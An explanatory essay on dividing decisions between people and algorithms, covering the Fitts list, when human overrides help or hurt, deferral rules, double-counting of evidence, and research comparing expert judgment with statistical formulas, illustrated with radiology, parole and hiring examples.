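# Dividing Work Between People and Algorithms: Who Should Do Which Part, and What Happens When People Override

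## The question and its basic concepts

When an organisation brings an algorithm into a job that people have always done, someone has to decide which parts of the job the algorithm takes over and whether people may change its output. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms call this problem function allocation and have written about it since the early 1950s. It now also arises in hospitals, courts, hiring offices and warehouses, with algorithms that range from a points formula on a sheet of paper to a large neural network. The usual advice is to give people and algorithms the parts each does best. Many studies find that when people have the final say, they make a good algorithm's decisions less accurate, while others find that people catch its errors.

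Reading a chest X-ray involves several tasks that could be divided between a person and an algorithm. A radiologist receives the image and the patient's history. She checks that the image is usable and belongs to the right patient, searches it for anything abnormal, works out what each abnormal area might be, and compares the image with earlier ones. She reads the history for symptoms, past operations and the question that the referring doctor wants answered. She then uses both the image and the history to rank the possible explanations, recommends what should happen next, and signs the report.

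These steps have different requirements. Searching for a small nodule is a visual task, and anyone with a set of confirmed cases can count the hits and misses. The patient's history matters because the same pale patch may be pneumonia in someone who has had a fever for three days and an old scar in someone whose image from five years ago also shows it. Signing the report makes somebody answerable for the result, which has little to do with accuracy.

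### Three arrangements

Allocation means giving a whole subtask or case to either a person or an algorithm. A hospital can divide the subtasks in advance, so that the algorithm might measure the width of the heart on every image while the radiologist does everything else. Or it can divide the cases, so that the algorithm alone reports the images it scores as clearly normal and a radiologist alone reads the others. A deferral rule determines when such a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

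Advice works differently because the algorithm and the person work on the same decision. The algorithm gives a recommendation, such as a probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist makes the final decision after seeing both the image and the recommendation. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she has overridden it.

Allocation and advice fail in different ways. Under allocation, the result depends on how well the designers sorted the work. A deferral rule that keeps the wrong images from the radiologist does harm no matter how good she is. Under advice, the result depends on how well she can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one on each image. Real systems often mix the two. If a deferred image reaches the radiologist with the algorithm's score attached, she is also receiving advice, and the score may sway her.

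### Synergy and augmentation

Whether a combination of person and algorithm "works" depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation is a measured result in which the combination performs better than the person alone. Synergy also requires the combination to perform better than the algorithm alone. If P, A and C are the accuracy of the person, the algorithm and the combination, augmentation means C > P and synergy means C > max(P, A).

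Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 800 of 1,000 chest images correctly, and an algorithm working alone reads 900 correctly. With the algorithm's advice, the radiologist reads 860 correctly, because she corrects 30 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides it on 70 images. A study that compares radiologists with and without the algorithm would correctly show a gain of 60 images. The study would also have to test the algorithm alone on the same images to show that the radiologist's involvement led to 40 fewer correct readings than the algorithm alone.

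Augmentation without synergy can occur only where the algorithm performs at least as well as the person, because when the person is better, a combination that beats the person also beats the algorithm. Leaving out an algorithm-only comparison therefore matters least when the algorithm is weak, and most when it is good enough that someone might seriously propose letting it decide alone. Even a full comparison needs an agreed measure of performance. In the figures above, a missed tumour and a false alarm each count as one error, but no hospital would treat them as equal.

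### The Fitts list

The principle of giving people and machines the tasks each does best can be traced to a study of air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which planned the future air traffic control system of the United States, paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked which functions people should perform and which machines should. They considered four possible roles for people: none, monitoring an automatic system, performing a few critical functions, and primary control with machines supplying the data and analysis. To help planners choose, they listed eleven comparisons, given here in shortened wording.

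| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | reasoning deductively, including computation |
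| reasoning inductively | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Engineers later nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his group based some of the entries on measurements. For speed, they cited flight tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correction after seeing their instruments. For pattern perception, they gave the everyday example of a person recognising his own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, which no instrument of the time could do. They admitted that other statements about human capacity were little better than informed opinion. They also qualified the whole comparison because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later, and the first item in their proposed research programme was to measure the relative abilities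 of people and machines properly.

The hedge was wise, because much of the human column is now out of date, although the machine column has held up. Even the list's best-known defenders, de Winter and Dodou (2011), conceded in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that computers could now reason inductively through machine learning, that statistical prediction competed with human judgment, and that computers surpassed people in some conditions at recognising faces, reading lips and answering factual questions. The entry on perceiving patterns would once have given the reading of an X-ray to a person, but it is no longer a safe reason for doing so.

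In 2011, de Winter and Dodou still assigned people the tasks of tracking the wider situation, reasoning inductively and improvising, but that division has also become dated. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that AI systems increasingly outperform people on complex tasks. They built a system in which a language model plans the work and decides when to consult a person.

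The principle is still used, although many of the entries no longer hold. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that most allocation methods still begin by comparing the capabilities of people and automation, and only then consider cost, regulation and workers' safety. Business writers have their own version of the principle. In *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, Collins quotes a book by Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson on the "standard partnership", in which computers do the arithmetic and record-keeping while people exercise judgment. McAfee and Brynjolfsson add that this partnership sometimes works badly, a doubt based on a long line of research comparing expert judgment with statistical rules.

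### Objections to the list, and the replies

In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in the existing lists but rejected how designers used them. In passages quoted by de Winter and Dodou, he argued that once a person becomes comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. Because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, Jordan saw them as parts of one system and thought it was a mistake to treat them as competitors for the same job. Fitts had already recognized the difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that if engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this shows only that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

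If Jordan is right, a designer who gives each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, will keep taking tasks from people until they have only the leftovers. Licklider's essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described something close to this in some large computer-centred systems, where the operators mainly performed functions that had proved infeasible to automate. Nobody had chosen those functions because people did them well, and together they may not make a job that a person can do.

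Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, challenged the assumption that a designer can move one step from a person to a machine and leave everything else as it was. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a method that only decides who does what misses its main effects. The 1951 report gives an example involving equipment far simpler than an algorithm. Air traffic control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. The assistants could give less help and, more seriously, stopped learning the controller's job by watching it. Fitts and colleagues thought the authorities might soon have to open special schools to replace the lost training.

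The same thing could happen in radiology if an algorithm takes all the clearly normal images. Diseased and borderline cases would make up a larger share of the radiologist's remaining pile, and she would see fewer of the ordinary chests that helped her learn to notice odd ones. Her accuracy on the old mixture of images would be a poor guide to her accuracy on the new one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made a similar general argument about industrial plants, that designers who automate a process but leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions may expand the problems with the human operator that they meant to eliminate.

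De Winter and Dodou answer that critics have judged the list as a design manual, when it works better as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have in fact automated. It does well as a theory because it is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and fits practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines took over the routine tasks and people kept diagnosis and planning. But a theory of this kind lacks most of what a hospital would want from the list, because designers' use of a principle is not evidence that the systems they build perform well. The defence is also inconsistent, since de Winter and Dodou say that the list should not guide engineering decisions but later write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated".

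De Winter and Dodou have a stronger case against the critics' alternatives to the list. They complain that theories of this type don't state explicitly whether to automate a function and are hard to refute by experiment, which seems fair. Dekker and Woods, for example, want designers to ask how people and automation can get along together. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) makes that more definite with two requirements: users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Both requirements are sensible for a system that gives advice, but neither settles whether a hospital should let the algorithm report normal images by itself.

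They also reply that the 1951 report contained many of the warnings that critics later used against it. Fitts and his group wrote that people are poor monitors of automatic machines, that controllers cannot take over in an emergency unless they were already following the traffic, and that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. The group also proposed having machines monitor people, so that equipment would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The report was therefore not naive, but the list can still be called naive, because its eleven entries include none of these points. Comparing how people and machines perform alone is still the natural way to begin an allocation. But the allocation changes the job, so someone has to measure the new arrangement in use to find out how well each then performs.

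### Reasons for keeping a step with a person

If an algorithm can attempt every step of a job, the designer needs a reason to leave any of them to a person. Tang and colleagues had to state such reasons explicitly because their language model breaks a task into steps and must decide at each one whether to call on its user. They group the reasons into capabilities, information and authority, and these categories also apply to jobs in which people remain in charge.

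The first ground for giving a step to a person is better skill. The person may perform the step more accurately, or be able to do something in the physical world that the algorithm cannot. This applies the Fitts principle to a single step, and it becomes outdated in the same way. Designers also need to measure the skill, which they do not always do. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, 32 participants planned trips or wrote stories, and the model learned about their capabilities from their self-ratings on a questionnaire. A radiologist's belief that she reads faint shadows better than the software should likewise be tested on confirmed cases.

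A person who is no more skilled than the algorithm may still have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Fitts and his group held that, other things being equal, the best-informed party should decide. The pilot knows about ice on the wings and the fuel remaining, and the ground controller knows about the weather and traffic over a wide area, so each should make the decisions that rest on those facts. With an algorithm, the informed person can also supply the missing fact instead of deciding. If a referring doctor knows that a patient once had part of a lung removed, the hospital can let the doctor override the algorithm or have the doctor enter the operation for the algorithm to use. Private information is a reason to consult the person who has it, but whether that person should also make the final decision depends on who weighs the fact better once both have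 it.

Authority, or responsibility, is another kind of reason to give a decision to a person. In the trip-planning task, the model left the trade-off between cost and comfort to the traveller because it was the traveller's to make, however well the model might have guessed the answer. A hospital or its patients may want a named doctor to answer for each report, and the law requires a human decision-maker for some decisions. Accuracy figures cannot refute such reasons, but they can show how many more errors result from following them, which was 40 more wrong readings per thousand images in the invented example above.

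## When a combination can beat both parties: the theory

Suppose a radiologist and an algorithm each read the same 1,000 chest images and decide whether each patient has pneumonia. Both are right on 700 images, only the algorithm on 150, only the radiologist on 80, and neither on 70. The algorithm's accuracy is 85% and the radiologist's is 78%. A perfect allocator, who always knew which of the two to believe, would reach 93%, since at least one of them is right on all but 70 images.

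The radiologist and the algorithm disagree on 230 images, and because the question has only two answers, exactly one of them is right each time. If a coin toss settled every disagreement, the combination would score 81.5%, the mean of the two accuracies. If q is the probability that whoever has the final say picks the right party in a disagreement, the combination gets (700 + 230q)/1,000 of the images right. It beats the radiologist when q is above 80/230, about 35%, so even a coin toss produces augmentation. Beating the algorithm as well requires a q above 150/230, about 65%.

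Following the algorithm every time also produces augmentation, raising the result from 78% to 85% without any skill. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies that found a benefit from advice used an algorithm more accurate than people. Such findings don't explain why a person should take part when neither law nor ethics requires it.

The threshold generalises easily. Let A and P be the accuracies of the algorithm and the person, and let d be the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right. If the algorithm is the better party, the combination beats it when

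q > 1/2 + (A − P)/(2d).

If the person is better, A and P change places. The threshold rises as the gap in accuracy widens and falls as the parties disagree more often. The two accuracies alone do not determine how often the parties disagree, which also depends on how many of their errors fall on the same cases. The table below keeps the accuracies at 85% and 78% and changes only the overlap between the errors.

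| How the errors fall | Only the algorithm right | Only the person right | Perfect allocator | q needed to beat the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never on the same image | 220 | 150 | 100% | above 59% |
| independently | 187 | 117 | 96.7% | above 62% |
| as in the example | 150 | 80 | 93% | above 65% |
| the algorithm errs only where the person does | 70 | 0 | 85% | impossible |

Real figures can look quite similar. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind people face when they check AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters alone were right on 12.7%, and the model alone on 15.5%, so a perfect allocator would reach 78.0%. By the formula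 above, a real allocator would need to pick the right party on about 55% of these questions, where only one was right, to beat the model. The automatic selection rules that Shi and colleagues tried mostly failed to produce a gain. Across 260 configurations, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single party.

### How often an override has to be right

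When the algorithm advises and the radiologist decides, the natural baseline is the score the algorithm would get if the radiologist accepted all its advice. On a yes-or-no question, each override either corrects an error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

A radiologist who overrides the algorithm at every disagreement is right 80 times in 230, or 35%, and accuracy falls to her own 78%. If she instead overrides on only 40 images and is right on 25, the number of correct diagnoses rises from 850 to 860. She has then chosen the right answer on 160 of the 230 disputed images, about 70%, so the rule about overrides and the threshold for q give the same result. With more than two possible diagnoses, the requirement is a little weaker because some overrides replace one wrong answer with another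 and leave accuracy unchanged.

The requirement changes far more when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a missed pneumonia does ten times the harm of a false alarm. When the radiologist overrides a "clear" reading, she prevents a miss if she is right and creates a false alarm if she is wrong. If s is the share of these overrides that are right, they reduce total harm when 10s > 1 − s, so s only has to exceed 1/11, about 9%. When she dismisses an alarm, a wrong override creates a miss, so she needs to be right more than 10 times in 11, about 91%. In general, the share of overrides that are right must exceed the harm from the error that a wrong override creates, divided by the combined harm of the two kinds of error.

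A radiologist might therefore change 100 clear readings to alarms, be right about only 20 of them, and still reduce total harm. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 79%, but preventing 20 misses would avoid 200 units of harm, while the 80 new false alarms would add 80. A study that weighted all errors equally would count these changes as a failure.

### When to pass a case to a person

Under allocation, the ideal rule defers a case to the person when her expected loss on it, plus the cost of her time, is below the algorithm's expected loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved a version of this rule for equally serious errors, ignoring the cost of time. The system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert's probability of being right on a case with those features is at least as high as the algorithm's probability for its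 best answer.

Suppose the algorithm is 80% sure of its answer on one image, and the radiologist is right on 90% of images like it. If using her time counts as 0.05 of an error, the expected loss from giving her the image is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, against 0.20 for the algorithm, so the image goes to her. If the algorithm is only 60% sure on a badly blurred image, and the radiologist is right on 58% of such images, the algorithm should keep it. An older approach, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to work by Chow in 1970, sets one fixed penalty for declining to answer. It would pass the blurred image to the radiologist because the algorithm is unsure, even if she would do no better.

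The rule has a weakness when the person has private information. It can use only the data available to the algorithm, so it reflects her extra facts only through her average accuracy on similar-looking cases. Suppose 100 images look alike to the algorithm, which is right on 80% of them. For 10 of the patients, the radiologist knows something decisive from the history and is always right, but she is right on only 70% of the other 90. Her average is 73%, so the rule leaves all 100 images to the algorithm. If she instead received the algorithm's recommendations as advice, she could override them for just those 10 patients and accept the rest, for an expected 82 correct answers. If she trusted herself on all 100, she would get 73. Advice is therefore better here only if she can tell when her disagreement rests on a fact rather than a hunch.

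### What extra information is worth

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of information as how much it could reduce the expected loss of someone who used it perfectly. An algorithm's worth as an adviser is its marginal value, the further reduction it offers a person who has already used everything she knows. For common measures of loss, such as squared error, they show that the actual benefit of advice equals this marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly, so advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

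An algorithm's marginal value can be much greater than its value on its own. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, each flags 70 who are sick and 999 who are healthy, so a person flagged by either one, considered alone, has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the doctor's and algorithm's errors are independent, both flag the same 49 sick people and about 10 healthy people, so a person with two flags has an 83.1% chance of having the disease. If treatment makes sense only when that chance is above 50%, neither party alone would treat anybody, but together they would treat the people with two flags.

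A perfect allocator could not achieve this, because both decisions available to it would be not to treat. The 93% ceiling in the opening example also applies to choosing between finished answers. People who pool the evidence behind their answers can sometimes get a case right that each would have got wrong alone.

The example depends on the two flags being independent. If the doctor and the algorithm rely on the same features of the image, the second flag adds very little. An excellent algorithm can then be almost no use to an expert, even though it would help a novice a great deal.

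### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose one patient in five with a cough and fever has pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as likely to appear on an image if the patient has pneumonia than if not. The radiologist sees the shadow. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 4 and gets even odds, or a probability of 50%. The algorithm then reports equally strong evidence of pneumonia. If it is reacting to the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she multiplies by 4 again and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

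Amin and colleagues built their model around this mistake because experiments have found it in several settings, including radiology. They calculate the loss it causes when the unknown is a quantity, such as the severity of a disease. Let b, h and a be the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the person's background knowledge, her own evidence and the algorithm's estimate, and let T be their sum. Let λ be the share of the algorithm's evidence that the person already has.

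A person who believes that the sources are independent gives them the weights b/T, h/T and a/T. If she were right, her mean squared error would be 1/T. But the shared evidence gives her estimate and the algorithm's a covariance of λ/h, so their errors tend to point the same way and cancel less. This adds 2 × (h/T) × (a/T) × (λ/h), and her actual error is

1/T + 2λa/T².

Suppose, for example, that the person has six pieces of evidence, her background knowledge is worth another six, and she already has two-thirds of the algorithm's information. The formulas of Amin and colleagues give the following mean squared errors, scaled so that background knowledge alone gives an error of 1.

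| Algorithm's pieces of evidence | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person who double counts | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, of which 2 shared | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6, of which 4 shared | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 9, of which 6 shared | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The weakest algorithm makes the double-counting person slightly worse than she was without it. With the middle one, she does better than either could alone. The strongest also helps her, but it would do better without her. A person who allows for the overlap never does worse for seeing the advice, although in the last row she only matches the algorithm, because it already has all her evidence. In general, advice always helps a double counter when the overlap is below one-half. When the overlap is above a higher limit, three-quarters with these numbers, the combination can never beat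 both parties, however good the algorithm is.

Amin and colleagues claim more than their own model supports when they conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if algorithms keep improving while people keep using them in the same way. In the model, an algorithm improves by gathering more evidence from the limited pool it can reach. If the person has enough evidence from outside that pool, the algorithm will exhaust the pool before it becomes good enough to act alone.

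### Where the errors fall and whom the person trusts

Another line of theory considers only error rates on different kinds of case, not the evidence. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give the example of doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common kinds of patient record.

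Suppose the doctor's error is 1 grade on the first kind of record and 0.5 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. If she relies mostly on herself for the first kind and mostly on the algorithm for the second, she favors the less accurate party each time, and the combined error is 0.79, worse than either party alone. If she instead gives three-quarters of the weight to the more accurate party each time, the combined error falls to 0.53, still worse than the algorithm's average of 0.5. The same weights beat both parties when each party's errors differ more between the two kinds of record. If her errors are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, each party's average is unchanged but the combined error is 0.45.

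If the doctor gives her own answer the weight w on some kind of case, the combined loss on those cases is the algorithm's loss plus w times the difference between her loss and the algorithm's. When the algorithm is better overall, synergy requires the average of that product across all cases to be negative. The doctor therefore has to give her own answer more weight on the cases where she is better, by enough to make up for being worse on average. Synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the doctor uses the same weight throughout.

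Donahue and colleagues also conclude that a combination that beats both parties must do worse than the unaided person on at least one kind of case. In the successful example above, the error on the second kind of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds of case correspond to groups of patients, this raises a fairness concern, because error rises for one group while the average error falls.

Their result about constant weights seems to contradict the table on double counting, where a person with fixed weights beats both parties in the middle row. The results differ because Donahue and colleagues assume the combined loss on each kind of case lies between the losses of the two parties. That assumption fits someone who picks one answer or the other, but not someone who averages two numerical estimates, because an estimate that is too high and one that is too low partly cancel. Synergy is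 therefore easier to reach for quantities, such as a sales forecast, than for yes-or-no decisions.

### Letting a formula combine the judgments

A statistical model can combine the person's judgment with the algorithm's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical model learned from images with known answers how reliable each party's confidence was and how closely their judgments were correlated. It then calculated the most probable category for each new image.

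Any second opinion might help, so one study used a harder test than synergy. A pair of one person and one network had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. It often did, because the correlation between a person and a network was only about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. In the study's formula, when two equally skilled parties have correlation ρ, their combined signal is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as one party's. The gain is about 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 20% at 0.4. A somewhat weaker algorithm can therefore be a more useful partner for a person than a second person of equal skill.

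Across 320 comparisons, the advantage appeared only within a fairly narrow band in which the person and the network had similar accuracy. By their calculation, the band would be wider, but still limited, if the errors of people and networks were uncorrelated.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, got similar results with a simpler formula, a logistic regression that weights each party's answer by its confidence. In one of their tests, neuroscientists and language models had to tell real abstracts from versions with altered findings. The models were more accurate, but adding a human to any team of models improved the team. When the formula ignored confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat all-model teams. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test items with a small gap between human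 and machine, because a human might have nothing to add to a far better model. Their result gives little reason to expect the same benefit when models are far more accurate than the experts.

Both formulas used cases with known answers to estimate how far to trust each party. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a decision-maker who is unsure how good the available information is. They show that she can still guarantee an improvement if the algorithm's errors are negatively correlated with her own, so that one party tends to be right where the other is wrong. But the correlations in the image study were positive, and Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between raters and models, so this kind of guarantee may rarely be available.

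### Designing advice for the person who receives it

So far, people have handled advice badly because they misjudged the evidence. A person may also judge the evidence correctly but be afraid to disagree with the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who personally suffers more for an error if the decision went against the algorithm's recommendation. The judge might face an audit or a public outcry, or might, as people ordinarily do, feel a loss more keenly when there was an obvious alternative.

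Suppose that jailing a defendant who would have behaved does 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who then commits a crime does 4. The judge should release anyone whose probability of offending is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and a release that goes wrong would also harm the judge personally, by another 5 units. Her threshold drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She then jails defendants whose probability she puts between 10% and 20% after considering the recommendation, even though she believes release would be better, so her private information about them is wasted.

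McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can limit the damage by recommending jail less often than would be best if the judge cared only about the outcome. The algorithm can also withhold a recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. This gives the judge less information, but it frees her to use her own in the borderline cases where it is most likely to matter.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) generalised their earlier argument. They split the result of giving advice into two parts: the outcome if people followed every recommendation, and the gain or loss when they didn't. Standard training maximises only the first part, which yields the best algorithm for deciding alone. An algorithm that is right 83% of the time but makes errors any radiologist can spot may be a better adviser than one that is right 85%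 of the time but makes errors nobody notices. The researchers tested the idea in an online experiment with a simulated hiring task. The best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. People who used it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm acting alone.

Designing recommendations is hard because it requires knowing how people will respond. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended action. For cases where data are scarce, they work out designs that do as well as possible in the worst case. But people may change their behaviour once they learn that a recommendation is not simply the algorithm's best guess.

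### How well people choose

We can use theory to work out how large q must be in the opening example, but not how large it is for any particular radiologist. The counts in the example may also change when the two parties stop working separately, because a person who sees the algorithm's advice may start to make its errors as well as her own.

Shi and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the joint answer of unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons for each. On the questions that the model got right, the raters' accuracy was 7.3 points higher with assistance. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. If a radiologist reacted in the same way, she would misread some of the 80 images that only she had read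 correctly. Even a perfect allocator could not recover those images, because her new answers and the algorithm's would both be wrong.

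## Expert judgment compared with statistical rules

For most of the past century, researchers tested whether people or formulas predict better by comparing them head-to-head. In these comparisons, an expert and a formula independently predict the same outcomes for the same cases, usually from the same data, and the researcher later counts how often each was right.

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

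Two prison psychiatrists had also assessed the prisoners. When they expected a man to keep his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they expected him to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's tally, with a cut-off of ten points, was right 86% and 51% of the time, so it did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could label the hard cases "uncertain".

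Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to two ways of combining data, not two kinds of data. A formula can include an interviewer's impression of a prisoner as easily as the prisoner's age, if the interviewer records the impression as a score.

### The record since 1954

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, posed the general question of whether informal expert judgment or a rule based on past frequencies predicts better. He limited it to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. In all but one of the roughly 20 studies he found, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better. By 1989 there were roughly a hundred studies, and a review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached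 much the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl later reported that formal methods almost always equalled or beat informal judgment across a wide range of outcomes (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

The best-known summary is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered predictions by mental health practitioners. In its strictest set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were more accurate in 52%, experts were more accurate in 10%, and the two were about equal in the rest.

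Ties between experts and formulas are therefore common. In Recht's breakdown of the 136 studies, 48% ended roughly level. A tie still favours the formula when the expert's time is expensive, because anyone could work out Burgess's score by hand from the file. But it also means that replacing the expert would often have saved money without improving the predictions.

### Why the formulas do well

An expert may rate the same file differently on Monday and Friday because she is tired or has just read an unusually strong application, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. Psychologists have measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by fitting a formula to an expert's past predictions, not to the actual outcomes, and then using it in her place. Dawes (1979) reviewed these studies in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* and found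 that the formula usually predicted better than the expert it copied. In one study, 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades, and the formula fitted to each student's predictions was more accurate than the student.

Some algebra shows how the imitation can predict better than the expert. Let r be the correlation between the imitation's predictions and the outcomes, and c the correlation between the expert's predictions and the imitation's. If her departures from the imitation are unrelated to the outcome, her own correlation with the outcome is c × r. With r at 0.50 and c at 0.80, that is 0.40, lower than the imitation's 0.50. If her departures contained enough insight, she would do better than the imitation. She usually does worse, which suggests that any insight is too small to make up for her inconsistency.

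Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that imitated them classified 72% correctly. After Goldberg rescaled the skewed financial ratios in the data, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. A simpler rule, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

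People also give too much weight to vivid facts. Dawes describes colleagues who answer a statistical table with a story about someone who earned an advanced degree in psychology despite an IQ of "only 130". He cites experiments by Nisbett and colleagues in which single stories often influenced people more than statistics from many cases. Experience may not correct the habit. An admissions officer may take credit for an admitted student's success even if the teaching was responsible, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

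Recht concludes that when researchers score predictions by their average accuracy, statistical rules win "almost by definition". If 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep their parole, a rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who sees only the records and predicts that 20 of the men will fail can expect to be right 62 times, about 56 of the 80 she expects to succeed and 6 of the 20 she expects to fail. No method that uses only the record can reliably beat 70.

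That goes a little too far. The argument shows that experts can't do better than a rule that uses the true success rate among future prisoners. A real formula has to estimate that rate from past cases, and an expert could beat a formula that estimates it badly. The argument also doesn't show how much worse experts do than the ideal rule, so the studies were still worth doing.

### Equal weights

Dawes also asked how good the formula has to be. The standard method, regression, chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and Corrigan compared it with formulas that weighted the variables equally or randomly. In both, they fixed only the direction of each variable, so a higher test score, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table shows average correlations with the outcome, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship.

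| Who predicted what | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinical psychologists: neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 Illinois students: first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon students: the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee: later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

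Formulas with random weights did about as well as those that imitated the judges, or better. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond showing whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction. Most of the formulas' advantage came from applying a reasonable set of weights consistently to every case.

Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights hardly alter the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated variables on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Regression can do better when it has plenty of data, as with the 861 psychiatric patients in the first row. But Dawes estimates that it needs 15 or 20 cases for each variable before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. The grade predictions used ten variables and only 90 students, and equal weights predicted better.

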